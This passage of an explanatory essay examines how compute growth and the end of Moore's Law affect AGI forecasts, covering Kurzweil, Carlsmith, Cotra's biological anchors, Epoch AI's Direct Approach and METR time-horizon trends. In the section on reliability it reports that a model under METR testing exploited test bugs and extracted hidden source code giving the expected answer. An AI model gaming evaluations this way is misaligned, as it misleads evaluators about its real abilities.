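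Robots with human abilities have not followed. Moravec knew that some systems would have to learn, and suggested that factories could train them on supercomputers and copy the results into cheaper machines. But he based his date on the cost of running a mind and didn't estimate the cost of training one. He also doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person, but AI companies now spend far more than that on a single training run.

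Moravec rejected predictions that chip progress would end. He pointed out that engineers had written many such warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, and that progress then sped up. He argued that laboratories usually have solutions ready before the industry needs them. He was right that progress would continue, but the replacement he favoured, switches based on the interference of electron waves, has not displaced ordinary transistors.

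### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end but thought it wouldn't matter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. He described integrated circuits as the fifth technology to make computing cheaper, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

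He estimated the brain's computing rate by counting connections:

*10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second*

He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each brain region does, and gave 10¹⁹ for simulating every connection in detail. It still gave 2023 as the date for the lower figure.

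Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 300 times less computing power than he had predicted. He had fitted a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. On that curve, computing power per dollar grows 2.2× a year by 2025, but the measured rate is 1.49×. At the measured rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations a second in about 2037, or in about 2048 if growth slows to 24% a year.

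Kurzweil's missed price target has not changed his forecast for AGI. In an email published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), he said he still expects AI by 2029 that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. The missed target needn't rule that out, because AI companies can easily afford the hardware. In 2023, ten H100s, which together could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, cost about $300,000. Kurzweil had also written that enough hardware was necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design, whereas developers trained neural networks on text.

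His other well-known forecast, a "singularity" in 2045, is harder to defend. He means a change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier history, and he told Science Friday that he was keeping the date. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his argument requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, as many as all human brains together perform. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, this would happen around 2095. Reaching that level requires a trillionfold gain, but present transistors allow only about 2,300-fold at current electricity prices, so this part of his forecast depends on a successor to the transistor.

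### How much computing the brain does

The most careful study of the brain's computing rate is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- estimating the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities;
- scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex;
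- dividing the brain's energy supply by the minimum energy of a computation, which gives an upper limit;
- inferring computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

He relied most on the first, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹.

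One H100 reaches the central figure at its peak speed. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could reach even 10²¹, so developers probably don't lack the arithmetic speed to run a mind. Carlsmith warns that a machine would also need enough memory and bandwidth, and that training a system takes much more computing than running it. One image classifier, for example, used about 10¹⁹ operations in training and 10¹⁰ to label a picture.

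In an early attempt to connect such estimates to Moore's Law, Peter McCluskey compared the cost of brain-scale computing with what an organisation might pay. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), published on his blog Bayesian Investor, used a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s for the brain, which would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour. McCluskey thought nobody would pay more than $100,000 to $1 million an hour. In the worst case, prices would have to fall by four orders of magnitude. If each took 12 years, starting from 2015, the hardware would become affordable in 2063. With values near the middle of his ranges, it was already affordable.

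Whether his forecast depends on Moore's Law therefore depends on where the brain falls in that range. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or less, chips were already cheap enough in 2017. If it takes 10²² FLOP/s and prices had stopped falling then, the hardware would always cost more than he assumed anyone would pay. He added 10 to 30 years for training and experiments, and expected the yearly chance of AGI to peak in the mid to late 2030s.

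### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She used Carlsmith's work to estimate that such a model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of its experience, ten times his central figure for the brain. She then considered several biological quantities, or anchors, that might indicate how much training it would need.

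The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At Carlsmith's central rate, that is about 10²⁴ operations, the same as Forethought's estimate. The evolution anchor uses the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since neurons appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations.

Between these extremes, Cotra assumed that developers would train a neural network of about the brain's size, with some 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters:

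*training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples*

The middle term, which she called the horizon, is how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning to run a research project might take months per example. Larger networks also need more examples. With one example per parameter, which simplifies her formula, each second of horizon requires 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Her genome anchor uses the same equation but bases the number of parameters on the information in human DNA, which makes it far smaller, and the horizon on the length of a human generation.

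| Anchor | Approximate compute needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³³ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of an hour to days | 3 × 10³³ to 3 × 10³⁶ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 3 × 10³⁶ to 3 × 10³⁹ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

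She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Some critics think even the evolution anchor is too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises the possibility that repeating evolution would also require simulating the world in which the animals lived.

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to some limit. These inputs gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, according to a later comparison by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050.

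She said her estimates of hardware prices were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. She also acknowledged spending even less time on algorithms than on the model's other main inputs.

### One anchor, with and without Moore's Law

Suppose that transformative AI requires a horizon of about nine hours, roughly a working day. The requirement is then 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020. Cotra's cost estimates imply that a dollar bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year. After five years, with prices halving every 2.5 years and algorithms improving at the same rate, the position in 2025 would be:

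*computing per dollar: 1.3 × 10¹⁷ × 4 = 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

*largest training run: $1 billion × 5.2 × 10¹⁷ = 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

*effective compute, with algorithms 4× as efficient: 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

The requirement is 4.8 × 10⁷ times as large, or 25.5 doublings away. Spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, chips add 0.4 and algorithms add 0.4, for a total of 1.3. Spending reaches 1% of the American economy in 2042, after 22.5 of the 25.5 doublings, and then grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. The last three doublings take until 2046.

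If chips had stopped improving in 2025, there would be only 0.9 doublings a year, or 15.6 by 2042. The other ten doublings would have to come almost entirely from algorithms, at 0.4 a year, and would take until 2065. Moore's Law, in the loose sense of cheaper computing, therefore brings the forecast date forward by 19 years in this case.

| Requirement | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving in 2025 | Difference |
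|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lifetime) | before 2025 | before 2025 | none |
| 10³² FLOP (horizon of half a minute) | 2037 | 2042 | 5 years |
| 10³⁵ FLOP (horizon of nine hours) | 2046 | 2065 | 19 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | 2070 | 2110 | 40 years |

These dates leave out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms and chips can improve, which would push the later dates back further. They also leave out a one-time sixfold gain she expected from specialising chips for AI, which would bring most of the dates forward by a few years.

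A freeze has a larger effect when the requirement is higher, because chips matter more once spending has reached its ceiling. The blog Cold Takes concluded from the report that even the most demanding requirements would probably become affordable this century. For the evolution anchor, the table supports this only if chips keep improving.

### How the forecast has aged

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that developers could train it mostly on short tasks.

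By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that year implied a later arrival. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions. On questions that matched inputs to Cotra's model, the superforecasters expected more expensive computing and lower spending than she did, but faster algorithmic progress. When Hadshar and the institute put those answers into the model, the chance of transformative AI fell to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

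The superforecasters' overall view was even more sceptical than this result. In the main tournament, their median forecast was a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% a year by 2100, which would be one sign that AI had transformed the economy. But by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and training costs already contradicted some of their technical forecasts for the end of 2024, even though the superforecasters had made these forecasts two years after Cotra made hers.

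Cotra's compute forecast for 2025 was accurate. Her inputs imply a largest training run of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest published estimate for any model is 5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch AI gave for Grok 4 in September 2025. Nobody has published an estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell exactly how close developers now are to any of the anchors.

She was much less accurate about growth rates. She assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3× a year and that training compute would grow 1.9× a year after 2025, compared with common estimates of 3× and 5×. Starting from Grok 4 and using the faster rates, but keeping her ceiling on spending, moves the nine-hour case from 2046 to 2030. If chips stopped improving now, it would arrive in about 2032, so the end of Moore's Law would delay it by less than two years rather than 19.

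Most of that change comes from algorithms, the input Cotra had spent the least time on. Updating only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date to 2033, while updating only spending and chips brings it to 2043, because spending soon reaches its ceiling.

The recalculated date of 2030 is probably somewhat too early, because it requires a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the size that Epoch AI thought feasible by then. The 3× figure for algorithmic progress may also depend partly on growth in computing. In that case, a freeze would delay the date by more than two years.

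Astral Codex Ten's early 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, similarly calls Cotra's premises impressively correct but her conclusion about twenty years too late, which also points to around 2030. The podcast version (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) says that serious discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved her model mainly by replacing the anchors with his own estimate. Nobody can know whether her anchors were right until AGI exists, but the calculation above shows that, on current trends, her dates would have been far too late even with correct anchors.

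### A requirement without the brain

Epoch AI tried to avoid biology altogether in its Direct Approach, published in 2023, which derives the required computing power from the scaling law for language models, in which part of a model's error is unavoidable. The approach assumes that if a model can write scientific papers that experts can't tell from real ones, it can probably do much of a scientist's work.

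The avoidable error, *L − E*, measures how much evidence each token of text gives about whether a model or a person wrote it. A perfect judge who starts with no opinion and wants to be 90% sure needs about 2.2 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 9:

*tokens a perfect judge needs ≈ 2.2 ÷ (L − E)*

Epoch AI guessed that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge, and that a transformative model should be able to fool them for about 21,000 tokens, a few papers' worth of text. A perfect judge would then need about 400 tokens, so the avoidable error has to fall to 2.2 ÷ 400 = 0.0055. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, reaching that error takes at least about 10³⁴ FLOP, used to train a model with about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens.

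Epoch AI treats such a figure as an upper bound, because there may be ways to automate science that need less computation than imitating scientists' writing. It therefore moved the whole distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023. This lowers the requirement in the central case to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In 2023, developers could afford about 2.4 × 10²⁵, six orders of magnitude below the requirement. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow about 3× a year and that algorithms would improve about 2.3× a year. If chips also improved about 1.6× a year, developers would reach the requirement in 2029, the median date in Epoch AI's full simulation. Without better chips, they would need about a year and a half longer.

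The delay may be even shorter because companies would keep their chips longer if better ones stopped coming out, an effect that Epoch AI includes but most forecasters ignore. Epoch AI assumes that a company keeps chips for three years if they improve 30% a year, but for twelve if they stop improving. Each dollar then buys four times as much computing over the chip's life, equivalent to almost three years of progress at 1.6× a year. Twelve years is a long time for a chip under heavy use, and electricity costs would offset some of the gain. But even if chips lasted only five years, the saving would make up for about one year of lost progress.

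The simulation gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but Epoch AI warned that these figures were not its overall view. The guesses about human judges are very uncertain. The scaling law comes from ordinary internet text, and the model in the central case would need almost 9,000 times as much text as Common Crawl contains. A paper can also be convincing without reporting a real discovery. The approach replaces assumptions about the brain with assumptions about what imitation can achieve, which are no easier to test.

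### Yudkowsky's objection

In a December 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called forecasts from biology "the trick that never works". He argued that they all fail because the amount of a resource the brain uses is no guide to how much a different design will use. Nobody would have predicted AGI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, and he thinks the same objection applies to computation. In his view, an AGI will use some algorithm that nobody has found yet, and the amount of computing it needs depends on that algorithm. Better ideas could make AGI possible with far less computing than the anchors suggest, and without them, reaching an anchor would not produce AGI.

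Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says his figures don't directly show the minimum computing power needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. They indicate how much computing power would probably be enough for someone who already had the right software. The figures therefore support a claim about what is possible, but they don't predict when AGI will arrive, since finding the software could take any amount of time.

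Cotra's defenders reply that her wide range of anchors expressed this ignorance, and that the amount of computing has predicted progress in AI better than most alternatives. Astral Codex Ten credits her with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving and that companies would pay for them, when many of her critics expected neither. A review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, also finds that computing trends have predictive value. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts based on computing now centre on the 2030s. They add that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check any method against. Surveys of AI researchers have been no steadier. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between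 two surveys a year apart.

Rankings of animals and AI systems by the computing used in their learning give the reply some support. A 2022 list puts a roundworm at 10¹¹ operations, a honeybee at 10¹⁷, a raven at 2 × 10²², GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and a human at 10²⁵. More computing goes with more general ability, and the list's compiler expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032. But Grok 4 is already well past the human figure, so the pattern shows that more computing helps, which Yudkowsky can accept, but not how much is enough.

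The objection undermines any particular estimate of how much computing AGI requires, but the defenders are right that computing is worth tracking. How useful the forecasts remain depends on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra's anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. At her growth rate, effective compute would take 43 years to cross that range, so choosing the wrong anchor could make the forecast badly wrong. At 15× a year it would take about 14 years, and forecasters would not need to know the requirement very precisely. If spending levelled off and chips stopped improving, but algorithms still gained 3× a year, it would take 36 years. A slowdown in computing would therefore delay AGI and make its date harder to predict.

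## What slower growth in computing would do to capability trends

Forecasters can avoid guessing how much computing AGI needs by extending a trend in what AI systems can do. They most often use the time horizon, a measure created by the nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but so has computing, and a slowdown in computing would probably slow their growth too.

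### How METR measures a time horizon

In 2026, METR's test set had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a program can check. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take more than eight hours. For most tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals start each task with no prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might be much faster.

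An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its notes on the method, METR (2026) gives the curve as:

*chance of success = σ(slope × (ln h − ln t))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and σ is the S-shaped curve used for the Capabilities Index, so the chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

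The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster.

### The trend since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× a year. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later.

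The trend is steeper if the fit leaves out the older models:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the speed-up in the last column comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. But the old tasks also show a clear speed-up.

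METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

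### How reliable the numbers are

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the January task set. METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and by early 2026 the best models were failing few tasks. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates too.

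Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR scored runs with cheating that METR had no robust figure.

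METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more dependable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but with horizons doubling every four months, that would move a milestone by less than five months. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with every further doubling. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the measured growth rate wrong as well.

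The same proportional increase in task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, may also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let task difficulty vary freely with length and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

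Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects METR's measure altogether, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Data from inside AI companies give him some support. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 33 to 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's results implies. So a week-long horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to whether AI could do a week of a researcher's work. The measure is still useful for studying how progress responds to computing, because that depends only on how fast the horizon grows.

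### Deriving horizon growth from compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and METR's Becker worked out how the time horizon would respond to slower growth in computing. Their argument has five steps, in which "growth" means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm.

First, the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

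*horizon = F(A × C)*

*F* can be any smooth function.

Second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

*yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth of *A* is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improved too fast, A^β would outgrow E^λ and progress would slow. If they improved too slowly, the opposite would happen. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the two in balance:

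*growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E*

While compute grows as quickly as it has, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months.

Third, let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then:

*growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*

Fourth, assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, so that both match the growth of a company's total research compute:

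*growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute*

Fifth, the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If λ ÷ β is fixed, γ must also have stayed constant, even though compute grew a great deal. This is possible only if *F* is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

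Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. The product γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) is then 0.89, so with compute growing 5× a year, the horizon would grow 4.2× a year and double every 5.8 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can test whether γ is constant without waiting for a slowdown. Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models come in several sizes, and within each family the developers used nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

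Whitfill and colleagues ran Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They inferred the other horizons from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The resulting 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for all of them explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

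The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest and wasted some of its compute. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least that could have achieved the same prediction error, the R² rose to 0.949. The slope of this fit is the 0.454 quoted above, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon.

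The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Growth in training compute explains only part of the growth in the horizon that METR measured. Attributing the rest to algorithms gives algorithmic progress of 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2× to 37×. The central estimate is close to the usual 3×, but also includes progress in the later stages of training.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it rests on two model families. It also covers only the link from compute to the horizon. The claim that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to experiment compute is more disputable, and comparing models built with the same algorithms can't test it.

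### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues turned the result into dates using OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. From 2030 on, they assumed that compute would keep growing at the rate in the forecast's last year.

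With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period after 2028. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability requires less growth and comes only two years late.

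These delays come from slower spending alone. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the computing a dollar buys keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so if chips improve more slowly, the delays will be longer than they calculate.

If METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached a one-week horizon in 2026, earlier than the projection implies. On the old trend, a one-week horizon comes a little over a year before a one-month horizon, which puts it in late 2027 at the earliest.

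Kwa and colleagues wrote that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length that people can. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so a forecaster has to choose a finite horizon, such as a month or a year, at which to count AI as general enough.

### What a freeze in chip prices would do

The same model can show what happens if chips stop getting cheaper. As an illustration, suppose that research compute now grows 5× a year, like the largest training runs, and that the horizon doubles every four months. The new doubling time is then:

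*new doubling time = 4 months × ln 5 ÷ ln(new yearly growth of compute)*

If computing per dollar stopped improving, compute would grow 3.4× a year, and the doubling time would rise to about 5.3 months. If spending levelled off instead and chips kept improving 1.49× a year, the doubling time would rise to about 16 months.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if algorithms kept improving 3× a year however little compute researchers had.

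| | Growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms always improve 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5× | 4 months | 4 months |
| Spending grows, chips improve 1.24× a year | 4.2× | 4.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Spending grows, chips stop improving | 3.4× | 5.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Spending flat, chips improve 1.49× a year | 1.49× | 16 months | 7.2 months |
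| Spending flat, chips improve 1.24× a year | 1.24× | 30 months | 8.2 months |
| Spending flat, chips stop improving | none | ever longer | 9.9 months |

Going from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings. That would take just under two years on recent trends, two and a half years if chip prices froze, and more than seven and a half if spending stayed flat while chips kept improving. The slower chip progress that TSMC's plans suggest, 1.24× a year, would add less than three months if spending keeps growing and more than six years if it stays flat.

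The illustration assumes that all research compute grows as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, because the data on training runs are far better. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that experiment compute grows only about 3× a year. If all research compute grew at that rate, better chips would account for 36% of its growth instead of 25%. Freezing chip prices would then lengthen the doubling time to 6.3 months, and a plateau in spending would lengthen it to only 11 months.

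### Where the model could fail

Whitfill and colleagues leave out research labour, and with it the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make up for slower compute growth. They say their forecasts hold only until such a software feedback loop begins. Including human researchers changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

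AI labour could grow much faster than that. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46%. How far AI labour can replace compute is still in dispute, but if these gains continue, a model that omits AI labour will probably overstate the effect of a chip slowdown.

The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests a longer delay. Some of the flattening remained after the adjustment for wasted compute, so γ may fall as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each milestone takes more compute than the one before, so more of the growth in compute has to happen after the slowdown begins.

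Kwa and colleagues had expected a milder effect. They thought limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this investment helps only if it pays for experiments.

### Whether compute growth explains the faster trend

The derivation relies on a constant growth rate for the horizon, but the horizon has grown much faster since 2024. The model can still be right if research compute also grew faster. To shorten the horizon's doubling time from 196 days to 3.6 months, compute growth would have had to rise from 5× a year to about 18×.

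No public data show compute growing at anything close to 18× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year over the whole period since 2020, and growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. In Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI, research compute grew at a roughly constant percentage rate from 2018 to 2025. The fastest recent growth is at Anthropic, whose spending on compute was growing 4× a year in 2026. If prices fell as fast as before, its compute grew about 6× a year, and some of that compute served customers. Outsiders could have missed a modest rise in compute growth, but they are unlikely to have missed a rise to 18× a year.

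Part of the acceleration could be an artefact of the scale, because models crossed Fithian's easy stretch between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. That can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a one-hour horizon, was already past that stretch, and the horizon doubled every 3.7 months from there to Claude Opus 4.5.

A better explanation is that in 2024 developers began to devote much more of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers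 automatically, as they can for METR's tasks. However, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps by August of that year, only a doubling time of about 135 days. METR's figure of 3.6 months also shows no sign yet of the predicted slowdown.

AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. According to Naam, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that by October 2026 AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because METR had to redact its study heavily.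 The horizon trend had already sped up well before October 2025, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have started that speedup.

The effect of a chip slowdown depends on which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, the horizon should eventually return to doubling every 196 days at the present rate of compute growth. Frozen chip prices would then lengthen the doubling time to 8.6 months, and flat spending with improving chips would lengthen it to 26 months, both much longer than in the table. If research done by AI is now driving the trend, the horizon could keep growing quickly after compute growth slows, and all the doubling times calculated on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute would be too long.

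## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that people and budgets set the pace of research independently of progress in AI. Several forecasting models instead include a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research, so progress in AI changes how fast further progress comes. The stronger this loop is, the less the end of Moore's Law matters, because better algorithms can make up for chips that have stopped improving.

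### The condition for acceleration

Most of these models build on the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, with research effort in place of experiment compute:

*yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β*

As before, β reflects how much harder ideas become to find. In these models, research effort depends on staff, chips and how good AI has become, whereas in a fixed projection it depends only on staff and chips.

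Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides growth by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if β is below 1. Doubling the total research done so far gives 1/β doublings of efficiency, so this condition means that each doubling of total research must yield more than one doubling of efficiency.

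Small differences in this yield lead to very different outcomes. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take on fixed chips if the first doubling took a year.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
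| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

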